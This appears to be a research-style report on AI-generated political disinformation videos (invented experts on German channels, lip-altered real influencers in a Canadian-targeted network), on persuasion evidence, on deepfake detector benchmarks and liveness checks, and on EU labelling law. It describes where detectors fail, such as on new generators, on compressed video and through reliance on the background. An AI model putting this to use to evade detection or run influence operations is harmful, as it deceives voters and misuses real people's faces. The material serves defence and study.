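The commentators on 47 YouTube channels about war and German politics did not exist. Jiří Grygar's son could tell viewers that his father had not recorded the fake lectures, but nobody could do the same for these commentators. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) drew on research by CeMAS, a German non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism.

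### The German-language network

CeMAS found the channels in July 2026 and could analyse 38 of them. *Der Experte existiert nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that by 7 August these had 66,168 subscribers, and their 1,876 videos had about 7.55 million views and 29,399 comments. The audience was modest, averaging about 4,000 views per video and 1,700 subscribers per channel. CeMAS could not determine how much of the activity was genuine, but Frühwirth (2026) sees signs in users' behaviour that the videos reached some real people (*This Expert Does Not Exist*).

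The figures had faces, voices and recurring roles, and posed as experts on politics, war and international conflicts. Most of their videos covered geopolitics, especially the wars in Iran and Ukraine, but 795 (42%) dealt with German domestic politics.

The clearest evidence of how the videos were made is a recording of the production process, published by mistake, which shows the avatar program HeyGen. The same avatars appeared more than once, and some videos had both German and English versions. Along with similar designs and publication times, this suggests that the channels were coordinated.

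Nobody has identified the operators. The production video also showed menus in Cyrillic script and a keyboard with Latin and Cyrillic letters, which suggests that someone involved speaks Russian. But millions of people outside Russia use such keyboards, and Wannenmacher stresses that the video does not prove a Russian origin or a government client. The motive is also unclear, and Frühwirth notes that other cases of this kind have shown signs of both financial and political motives.

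Many of the videos carried YouTube's notice about synthetic or altered content, but according to CeMAS the notice did not make clear that the whole speaker was artificial. YouTube requires the notice for realistic synthetic people, voices, places and events, so a viewer could easily think it referred to something else in the video, such as a picture of a burning tank. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), a study for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, covered more than 300 similar accounts and channels. It found labels on most of the YouTube videos and none on the other platforms. No one has shown that this network and the German one are connected.

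### False claims and partisan opinion

The videos on domestic politics often presented Germany as collapsing, blamed the government and the established parties, and treated the rise of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) as the result. Many Germans hold this opinion. A fact-checker can check an unemployment figure in such a video, but not the judgment that the country is finished. Wannenmacher notes that not every video contained a demonstrably false claim.

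Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) describes a clearer case, which may be unrelated to the 47 channels. A synthetic newsreader claimed that the established parties could manipulate the postal vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt to cheat the AfD of victory. The newspaper calls the story pure invention.

An opinion video can also deceive people about who holds the opinion. A viewer will probably give a gloomy forecast more weight if it comes from an apparent economist than from a stranger, but here the economist did not exist. If she then searches for the topic and finds several other experts who agree, she may believe she has verified the forecast. Wannenmacher sees this false consensus as the larger problem, because one producer may have created all of the experts.

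A platform can act against these videos because the expert is invented, without judging their politics. If it removed every video that predicts Germany's decline, it would also remove a good deal of ordinary commentary.

### Real influencers with new words

A second network, aimed at Canadians, used real people's faces. *Stolen Faces* (Steel et al., 2026), a McGill University report, traces one of the network's videos to Ashley Hetherington, an American content creator. In June 2026 she posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October an Instagram account called Raven posted a video in which she seemed to discuss Canadian job losses, American tariffs and Alberta's referendum.

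Raven had taken the first 21 seconds of her video, added an AI voice and re-edited her lips. The clip then ran forwards and backwards for 200 seconds. The McGill researchers compared it with the original by measuring how closely the pixel values matched, with 1 meaning identical. The median score was 0.90 for the hair and 0.84 for the eyes, but only 0.61 for the mouth.

The researchers then looked for other accounts that used the same format, titles, captions and typing errors. They found 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram. Between 7 August and 4 November, these 293 accounts posted 3,201 videos, which received 22.1 million plays. The network's output grew from two videos a day to 108 and was still increasing when data collection ended, so the real totals are probably higher.

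About 18 million of the plays were on TikTok. Most of the network's followers there were registered in Canada and the United States, but they numbered only about 30,500. Unless bots produced a large share of the plays, TikTok's recommendations must have brought most of the audience. The number of plays is also not the number of viewers, since one user may see dozens of these videos.

The most-watched videos that the researchers checked contained clear falsehoods. One invented story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump, received 5.1 million plays, or 23% of the total. The researchers did not fact-check all 3,201 videos, so the share that was false is unknown.

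Some of the opinions contradicted each other. In a single week, one account used the same clip of the creator Andrei Jikh for six different scripts. In one he said that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that the country was building a future beyond the United States. An operator who sincerely held either view would be unlikely to publish both.

None of the videos disclosed the use of AI, and TikTok's own label appeared on only 4% of those that used real creators' footage. The researchers could not identify the operators or their purpose. Activity fell when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. These signs are suggestive, but they are weak evidence of who paid for the work. Unlike other networks the same centre had investigated, this one had no visible way of making money. The study did not measure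 whether the videos changed anyone's opinion.

### Who can complain

Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old who comments on Canadian and American politics, learned about AI copies of himself when followers sent him the videos. "The words coming out of my mouth weren't my words", he told Serapio (*AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, 2026). He can publicly deny the statements and report the accounts. On 20 November, TikTok followed YouTube in introducing a detection tool for public figures (Euronews, *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures*, 2026).

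An invented expert is not a real person, so there are no followers who know them, and nobody can enrol the face in such a tool. There is also no original video to compare with the fake. The McGill researchers could show exactly what Raven had changed because Hetherington's June video still existed, whereas CeMAS had to look for patterns across channels.

Sadek and Turner found recurring invented personas on more than 150 of the accounts and channels, and imitations of real people, such as the broadcaster Rachel Maddow and the retired colonel Douglas Macgregor, on over 140 YouTube channels. One persona appeared so often, on 154 channels, that viewers made a meme of it. This repetition helps researchers, but an operator can avoid it by generating a new face for every channel. Sadek and Turner could not find out where the faces came from. Some may belong to actors who licensed them to an avatar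 company, as with the stock avatars used in state propaganda. Those actors could still complain.

An invented figure can also harm a recognisable group. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *New CAM Study Exposes Network of Fake AI-Generated ‘Rabbi’ Accounts* describes 63 YouTube channels whose synthetic rabbis spread antisemitic tropes. The videos misrepresent Jews, and rabbis in particular, but no individual rabbi could file a likeness claim because the rabbis shown are invented. Anyone who complains about such channels has to do so on grounds of hate speech, spam or deception.

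### What the lecture format adds

In an interview or debate, someone may ask an expert how she knows something, but an expert who speaks alone on video can make one claim after another unchallenged. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found two channels on which a synthetic Jack Smith, the former US special counsel, recited scripts of roughly 10 to 15 minutes about the legal troubles of Donald Trump and his allies. The videos received more than a million views.

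ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) argues that people have learned to trust someone who looks and sounds like a journalist. It also describes at least 40 Chinese-language clips about Singapore in which different synthetic narrators read identical anti-government scripts. The different faces can make the repeated text look like a conclusion many people have reached, rather than spam from one source.

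A realistic face seems to make an AI-generated expert more convincing. *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, by Baake, Schmitt and Metag, tested avatars that explained science to 491 participants, who found the more realistic avatars more trustworthy. A teacher whose students already know her can follow Wu's advice to use a slightly artificial avatar with little loss of trust, but a false expert needs to look real to be believed.

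People remembered about as much from avatar lecturers as from filmed ones, so they may remember a false lesson just as well. None of the experiments on synthetic lecturers tested this.

### Whether video persuades more than text

Specialists tend to expect the most harm from video. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated video deepfakes about half a standard deviation more threatening than AI-generated text. They considered political video especially dangerous, though not clearly more dangerous than political audio. On health topics, they rated text the most threatening.

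Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, showed fabricated political scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans as video, audio or text. Up to half of the participants believed the videos, but they were no more likely to believe a story as video than as audio or text. This is the most direct comparison of the three formats, although it measured whether people believed that an event had happened, not whether they changed their political views.

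*The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared genuine political videos with transcripts in two experiments with about 7,600 people. Participants were more likely to believe that the speaker had really said the words when they saw the video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes. A synthetic video may therefore convince viewers that Bennett said something about Alberta without doing much to change their views on Alberta.

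Text alone can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. However, the models in these conversations could answer each person's objections, whereas a lecture gives everyone the same speech.

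It is harder to get people's attention outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with the result stated in the paper's title. Similarly, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on professional American campaign advertisements and found that seeing one shifted vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. A single viewing of a looped clip of Hetherington would probably not do much better, although a small effect could still matter in a close vote if enough people saw the clip.

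The practical advantage of video may be distribution. TikTok recommends videos, so an operator who wants to reach its audience needs to make them, and a talking face is about the cheapest kind to produce. The evidence on the German and Canadian networks supports claims about their reach, but not that they changed votes.

### Genuine recordings that people dismiss as fake

Once people know that software can make anyone appear to say anything, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

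The best evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician respond. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation won more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments took place before convincing synthetic video was cheap, so the tactic may work better against video now.

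*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the problem in Sudan, where trust in institutions is low and wartime propaganda is common. The study uses "perceived deepfake" for material that people reject because they suspect it was made with AI, and warns that this scepticism can lead them to reject the truth. It favours explaining the public's reactions by motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's side. If so, a technical finding that a recording is genuine will mainly persuade people who wanted the recording to be genuine.

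Honest people can have the opposite problem, as the Maryland principal Eric Eiswert did when people believed a fake recording of him.

Copying a real person's face contributes directly to the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Bennett publishes genuine political videos, and his viewers now know that false ones are circulating. If he said something embarrassing about Alberta, he could blame the network, and some followers would believe him. Invented experts have no genuine recordings to disown, but they harm real, obscure experts who resemble them, such as an economist with 300 subscribers who films in front of a plain bookcase.

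### Do cheap edits and ordinary lies matter more?

Sceptics argue that synthetic faces get too much attention. Columbia Journalism Review observed that deepfakes did not play a large role in the 2024 American election. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-assisted influence campaigns that favour quantity over quality, which suggests that their operators value the savings more than a perfect imitation.

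Plain text and pictures can mislead people too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), the McGill centre behind the study of stolen faces, also checked 5,894 posts on Facebook pages about Canadian news and found 54% of them false or unsupported. These posts typically combined a real subject with an invented quotation or statistic.

The most useful comparison for AI-generated experts is with real presenters. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) investigated a network of YouTube channels where actors posed as independent commentators and read scripts that appeared to come at least partly from language models. The scripts attacked Democratic politicians, often under false headlines. One actor who had played an opponent of Trump later appeared on a pro-Trump channel. A casting notice from the company linked to the network offered $26 per video.

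The table lists these channels alongside the synthetic ones. It also includes a group of anonymous British channels that, according to The Guardian's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025), used AI-generated content against the Labour government.

| Network | Who appears | Videos | Views | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-language channels | Invented experts | 1,876 | 7.55 million | About 4,000 |
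| Accounts aimed at Canadians | Often real influencers with altered lips | 3,201 | 22.1 million | About 6,900 |
| Antisemitic channels | Invented rabbis | Over 3,300 | 30.7 million | About 9,300 |
| American political channels | Paid actors | Not published | Over 45 million | Not known |
| Anti-Labour channels | Anonymous makers | Over 56,000 | Almost 1.2 billion | About 21,000 |

The platforms count views differently and the periods vary, so the table shows only rough orders of magnitude. Even so, the actors drew a larger audience than the German and Canadian networks combined. But synthetic presenters can be popular too. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used synthetic newsreaders and fabricated headlines about the war in Ukraine. The subject and the headline probably explain more of the difference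 in views than whether the presenter is an actor or synthetic.

The sceptics are largely right about the Canadian case. The Trump ultimatum was an ordinary fabrication that would have worked as a Facebook post, and looping 21 seconds of film with an altered mouth is close to a simple edit. Most viewers could not have been relying on Hetherington's political authority, since she was talking about dating. But copying someone's face is wrong in itself, even if it persuades nobody, and Hetherington and Bennett had to find out what strangers were making them say.

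In the German case, the operators could have hired actors. At $26 each, the 1,876 videos would have cost about $49,000, which a government or a moderately successful business could afford. Using real faces would also have avoided AI labels and detectors of synthetic faces. TNW, a technology news site, reported that YouTube removed 20 of the American channels after Tani's article, citing spam, so YouTube did not need to prove that a face was synthetic or a claim false.

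Synthetic experts saved the operators money and helped them stay anonymous. When Tani contacted one of the American actors, the actor confirmed that he was a paid spokesman and named the broker who had hired him. The German-speaking experts were synthetic, so journalists could not question them, and the best clue to who made them is still a keyboard in a video that somebody published by accident.

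## Testing deepfake detectors on real-world fakes

A program that could reliably identify a synthetic face from a single clip would have saved CeMAS much of its work on the German network. Many detectors look almost perfect in laboratory tests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them on material that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake.

Much of the material came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used from April 2024 and the general public from September. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items as real or fake by tracing original footage, reading professional fact-checks and looking for signs of AI. They left out items they couldn't settle. When the team's leader rechecked a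 sample of the videos, 6.6% of the labels differed, but only 2.1% were disagreements between real and fake.

### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each video a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a video counts as fake. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector flags at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of genuine videos that it flags by mistake:

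sensitivity = fakes flagged ÷ all fakes

false positive rate = genuine videos flagged ÷ all genuine videos.

Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine videos. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine videos score 0.6 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairings of a fake with a genuine video, so the AUC is 0.75.

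None of these measures depends on how common fakes are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos:

100 × 0.90 = 90 fakes flagged

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 genuine videos flagged

90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15% of alarms correct.

The detector is still useful for sorting. A moderator reviews 585 videos instead of 10,000, and only 10 fakes remain among the other 9,415. But a platform that automatically deleted every flagged video would remove 495 genuine videos along with the 90 fakes. For half the flagged videos to be fake, the false positive rate would have to fall to 90 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.9%.

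The same detector's alarms are much more reliable for someone who checks only suspicious clips. If half of the 10,000 videos were fake, 4,500 of its 4,750 alarms, or 95%, would be correct. Jiří Grygar's son, who already knew that his father had not recorded the lectures, could have trusted an alarm far more than a platform that scans everything could.

### Results on the fakes of 2024

On the test data from their original publications, the three open-source video detectors in the study had AUCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87. On the 2024 collection they scored 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50, so two of them did little or no better than chance. Chandra and colleagues reported average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the video scores in their table give a fall of about 41%.

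Commercial detectors did better. The best one for video was 78% accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. The best one for audio was 89% accurate, but that figure is probably too high, because when the labellers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake.

Retraining open-source detectors closed most of the gap between them and commercial ones. After retraining on 60% of the collection, the best open-source video detector was 75% accurate on the rest. Chandra and colleagues suspect that commercial detectors do better mainly because they have better training data.

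These tests were harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tended to submit clips they could not judge themselves. A detector might do better on a random sample of uploads. The fakes are also two years old, and generators have improved since.

### What detectors look for

Lips close for the sounds p, b and m, so a mouth that stays open during one of them is suspicious. SpeechForensics, a detector that *BabelFake* evaluates, turns the sound and the lip movements into series of numbers and checks whether the two match over time. Its training data contains only genuine videos.

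Mismatches between lip movements and speech are becoming less common. *Avatar V* (2026) reports that an avatar generator scored 8.97 on a standard measure of lip synchrony, compared with 7.93 for real recordings. Developers can train a generator using a network that judges synchrony, as Wav2Lip's did, so high scores are unsurprising. Another network may still detect errors that this measure misses.

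Some detectors compare neighbouring frames to catch faults such as a tooth that appears and vanishes, or an earring that changes shape as the head turns. Software that scores frames one at a time and averages the results can miss these faults, because each frame can look fine on its own. Generators are also getting better at avoiding them, and Ditto's training objective explicitly penalises jitter.

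A generator can also leave regular patterns in the pixels, too faint for viewers to see. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that learn these "fingerprints" from large collections of real and fake pictures. Such detectors have reached 80 to 90% accuracy in published tests when applied to video frame by frame. Other methods examine bodily cues such as blinking, head position and the faint signals that a heartbeat produces in the face. Their accuracy ranges from 50 to 96%, and they need sharp video.

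If a video is supposed to show a particular person, software can also compare it with that person's usual way of moving. The software learns from genuine recordings, for instance, how she tilts her head when she stresses a word, and then looks for differences in the video. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) recommends a similar approach to telephone fraud, comparing the caller's voice with samples from the person he claims to be.

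This method cannot help with invented experts, who have no genuine recordings. It would probably also reject the lecturer's own welcome clip, which she approved and which has her face and tone of voice, because its head movements and speech rhythm come from other people.

### Why accuracy falls

A detector learns the flaws of the fakes in its training data, but fakes from a new generator have different flaws. Two of the open-source detectors in the 2024 test were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. After the detectors were retrained on a sample that included such videos, the difference shrank to about 5%.

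Compression can also make detectors less reliable. Video platforms save space by discarding fine detail that viewers will hardly miss, and that detail often contains the generator's traces. Re-recording a video from a screen adds the second camera's blur and noise. Raza points out that phone networks similarly distort the traces that audio detectors use. Genuine videos go through the same processing, and a detector may mistake the damage for signs of AI, so compression can increase false alarms as well as missed fakes.

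A laboratory test can hide these weaknesses. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of pictures. If most of the genuine pictures in a benchmark are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression, but it will then fail on a website that compresses every picture.

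### Talking portraits and current generators

Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test for talking portraits, *TalkingHeadBench*. They generated nearly 8,000 clips with eight programs and discarded about 63%, mostly for visible faults. They trained seven detectors on clips from some of the programs and tested them on clips from others. The best detector, TALL, had an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of the six main programs, even when neither the program nor the people shown were in its training data.

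This is a much better result than the one on the 2024 collection, but a detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes when false alarms are kept rare. On the hardest program, TALL had an AUC of 0.97 but caught only 48% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. In the example with 10,000 videos, that would mean 48 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Another detector had an AUC of 0.99 on a different program, but caught 58% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1% and 6% at a rate of 0.1%. The 6% figure is rough because the test used at most 1,600 genuine videos, and 0.1% of those is one or two clips.

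Xiong and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture influenced TALL's classifications. On the hardest program, TALL made many of its mistakes because it relied on the background instead of the face. A detector that relies on the background might do badly when the lecturer moves to a different office.

BabelFake's fakes are newer. Its developers recorded 496 consenting people in five languages and made fakes of them with 11 video programs, most from 2025 or 2026. The best detector, SpeechForensics, had an overall AUC of 0.80. On the four programs that animate a portrait, its AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. It did worse on fake faces with genuine sound than on those with a cloned voice, for all five programs that the researchers tested both ways. No language was consistently harder than the others, which is mildly reassuring for translated lectures, though all five languages are European.

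*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest recent test. The researchers collected 271 genuine clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in an interview, and used an AI model to describe each scene. Seven generators, released between July 2025 and March 2026, then produced matching clips from the descriptions, and in some cases from the first frame of the genuine video. These generators draw the whole scene, so the clips have no seam between a fake face and a real background.

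Nine detectors trained on a collection of fakes from 2019 had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on a benchmark of face swaps and talking faces. On the new clips their AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.70, and the detector that had scored 0.94 fell to 0.50. When the fakes came only from commercial generators, that detector's AUC was 0.35, which means it tended to give genuine clips higher fake scores than the fakes. The clips had no sound, so the test could not include detectors that check whether lip movements match speech.

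Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from one of the newer open-source generators. The detector's average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 on the scenes they kept for testing, and it scored above 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. On the fourth it stayed at about 0.70. Retraining on a different open-source generator lowered the average to 0.72. The new fakes contain traces that software can find, but it is hard to predict which training data will help.

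The table gives the best AUC in each test and the data from which that detector had learned.

| Test | Fakes | Best AUC | Training data of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Clips in circulation in 2024 | 0.82 | Part of the same collection |
| Xiong and colleagues | Talking heads without obvious faults | 0.97 to 1.00 | Other talking-head programs |
| *BabelFake* | Portraits, altered lips and swapped faces | 0.80 | Genuine videos only |
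| Shykula and colleagues | Whole scenes from recent generators | 0.70 | Fakes from 2019 |

The tests differ too much for their results to be ranked, but training on similar fakes clearly helps. A company that keeps adding new fakes to its training data could do considerably better than the 0.70 in the last row. Someone who downloads a free detector from 2025 and runs it on a clip from this month should expect much worse results.

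False positives also matter to teachers who use no AI at all. Suppose a university checks 30 lectures that a teacher really filmed, with a false positive rate of 5%. On average, 1.5 of them will look fake, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Errors probably cluster by teacher, because the same face, camera and room appear in each teacher's lectures. Most teachers might have no false alarms, while a few might have many. The risk may also differ between groups. In BabelFake, the best detector had an AUC of 0.81 for White speakers and 0.75 for others. A university should therefore ask for the original camera file before it accuses anyone.

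### Checks during a live call

A detector that analyses a finished file is of little use to an employee who needs to know, during a video call, whether the chief executive on screen is real. Raza examined 13 widely used benchmarks and found that none tests live conditions.

In a live call, the software or the other person can ask the caller to do something that is easy for a person but difficult for a live deepfake, as *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed. A live face swap copies the impostor's movements, so it can respond to requests, unlike the prepared video in the Arup theft. But an unusual movement may disturb the picture. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes an early animation program whose picture broke down as soon as the caller did more than talk and make basic expressions.

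Another check from the same period does not require the caller to move. The software displays a pattern on the caller's screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. According to *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022), live deepfakes of the time could not reproduce the reflection.

In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people to move makes face swaps easier to detect, using two face-swap programs. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then received several random requests, such as to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face. An existing detector, which had not been trained on video from either program, scored the video throughout. Its AUC was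 0.88 while people sat still and 0.99 across the movements.

The complete system also required the caller to finish each movement in time. It missed two of the 72 false faces and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11%. At that rate, a company checking 200 genuine calls a year would wrongly reject about 22 of them. False callers typically took about a second longer to complete the movements, but a slow connection could cause a similar delay.

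These rates are very uncertain because the study had only six volunteers. It didn't include talking portraits, which may fail in different ways. One kind of request worked worse against one of the programs than having the caller sit still, so Firc and colleagues recommend testing the requests again as the programs change. An honest caller who can't easily turn her head would need another way to prove who she is. If a caller asks for a large payment, a failed check is a good reason to hang up, but calling back on a known number is still necessary after a passed one.

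### How well people detect fakes

On average, people are not much better than chance at detecting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9 to 62.1). Accuracy for video was 57.3% (47.8 to 66.6). Both intervals include 50%, so neither result is reliably above chance. A later meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found 56.1% accuracy for still pictures of faces, which was slightly but reliably above chance.

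These averages combine crude fakes with excellent ones. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite video studies with average accuracies from 58 to 89%, and one in which people detected 71% of the easy fakes but only 25% of the very difficult ones. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people had an average AUC of 0.93, higher than that of any automated detector. They caught about 71% of the fakes and almost never mistook a genuine video for a fake.

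Viewers are worse at spotting fakes from current generators than older ones. In an experiment by Shykula and colleagues, mostly technical students watched five-second clips without sound. They correctly identified 52.6% of the new fakes and 76% of the genuine clips. They caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections. One generator started from a real first frame, and viewers judged only 25% of its clips to be fake, about the same share as for genuine clips. Several detectors identified its clips comparatively well, with AUCs of about 0.80 or more.

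People and software often detect different things. In BabelFake, viewers mistook only 11% of one portrait program's fakes for real videos, and SpeechForensics also easily detected most of that program's clips. But viewers mistook 47.5% of the clips from Avatar Forcing, the live portrait program, for real ones. Across all the programs, the fakes that fooled more people were only moderately harder for the detectors. Combining a viewer's judgement with a detector's score could therefore work better than using either alone. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) also raises this possibility.

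Sound doesn't necessarily help viewers spot a fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Familiarity with the person may help a little. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants judged whether a video really showed the person named. They were right 81% of the time overall and 73% of the time on fakes. That is well above the usual average, but the sample was small and different fakes could have changed the result.

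Training seems to help somewhat. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, accuracy was 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve it. The methods included practice with feedback, but also help from AI and exaggeration of the visible faults. In the later meta-analysis, the corresponding accuracy for still faces was 62.2%. Somoray and colleagues call the results of such efforts mixed. In *Warning*, an experiment with cloned speech, playing people examples beforehand raised their AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76.

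A viewer who calls every video fake catches all the fakes, so a course judged only by how many fakes its students catch can look successful when it has taught them only distrust. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analysed 1,768 people and found that they were worse at recognising genuine speech than at recognising most kinds of fake. Such scepticism makes it easier for liars to dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

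The students in the DF26 experiment wrongly called 24% of the genuine clips fake. With the same error rates, people judging the 10,000 videos in the earlier example would correctly flag about 53 fakes and wrongly flag 2,376 genuine videos, so only 2% of the flagged videos would be fake. Outside an experiment, people would probably be less suspicious and also miss more fakes. A course for university staff should therefore spend less time on checking teeth and earlobes than on how to find the original source.

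### A perfect detector and an honest avatar

Suppose a university ran an error-free detector on 10,000 lecture videos, including 2,000 avatar clips that the teachers had approved and 10 impersonations. The detector would correctly flag all 2,010 as synthetic, but only 10 of the alarms, or 0.5%, would concern a misuse. That share would fall further as more teachers adopted avatars. The detector would also not flag the deceptive American political videos with paid actors, because their faces and voices were real.

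Even the word "synthetic" can be too coarse. A translated lecture may have the teacher's real gestures, a generated voice and a redrawn mouth. The labellers of the 2024 collection sometimes confused such videos with ordinary dubbing, which leaves the picture untouched. A yes-or-no answer would put a lecture with a few corrected words in the same category as one generated entirely by AI. A perfect detector could in principle identify which parts the software had generated or altered, which would be more useful.

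Such a detector would settle disputes about where a recording came from. It would have disproved any claim by the maker of the false Grygar channel that the lectures were untouched recordings, and any claim that a genuine recording of Cole Bennett was fake. Watermarks and signed metadata also address a recording's origin, using information that its maker's software adds to the file.

For the lecturer's welcome clip, which already carries a notice, the result would confirm the notice but not her agreement.

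## The EU labelling rules applied to a lecture avatar

If the lecturer works in the European Union, the law probably requires the notice on her welcome clip. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the labelling duties between the company that makes the avatar software and whoever uses it.

The company is a provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the system's output so that other software can tell AI made it, and must give people a way to check for the mark. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for purposes that aren't purely personal. A deployer that publishes a deep fake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Viewers must be able to see or hear this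 disclosure without special software, so a hidden mark in the file isn't enough. Below, the Act's two-word spelling, "deep fake", refers to the legal category.

### What counts as a deep fake

The Act's definition covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. The content must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and somebody who saw or heard it would wrongly take it to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, divide this into four criteria, and a deep fake has to meet all of them:

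1. **Resemblance.** The content is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. **Existence.** The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower fails this test.
3. **Kind of subject.** It is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event. Persons include digital copies of real people and realistic invented avatars.
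4. **False appearance.** The content could mislead someone about whether it is authentic or truthful.

Authenticity is about how the content was made, and truthfulness is about whether it is correct. The definition joins them with "or", so the welcome clip can give the correct assignment deadline and still fall into the category if students would believe that the lecturer had filmed it.

The test is whether the content could mislead the people likely to watch it, including any children or elderly people among them, regardless of what the deployer intended. Viewers' expectations also count, so special effects in a film are usually not deep fakes. A deployer who shows a clip only to subscribers need not consider whether a copy could mislead other people.

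A labelled clip is still legally a deep fake, because the classification depends on how the clip would appear. The deployer meets the resulting duty by labelling the clip. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who has to label

The largest exclusion is for personal use. According to the European Commission, the Act does not require people to label deep fakes that they make in a personal capacity and post on social media. The students who make a parody of their lecturer would therefore be exempt, and the fan who translates her lecture for free probably would be too. An activity becomes professional if it regularly earns money or is part of someone's trade or occupation. Other laws still apply to private users, and the provider still has to mark what its software generates.

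The lecturer makes the clip as part of her occupation, so it is not personal. If she makes it on her university's instructions and under its control, the university is the deployer. But lecturers often choose their own methods, and none of the Commission's examples involves an employee with that much freedom. A sensible university would settle the matter by making somebody responsible for the label.

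The maker of the fake Grygar lectures was probably a deployer too, since a channel that seeks regular advertising income is a business. Living outside the EU does not exempt someone who posts deep fakes on the open internet. YouTube is not a deployer when it only hosts a video. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as election disinformation, and it lists prominent labels as one of the possible measures.

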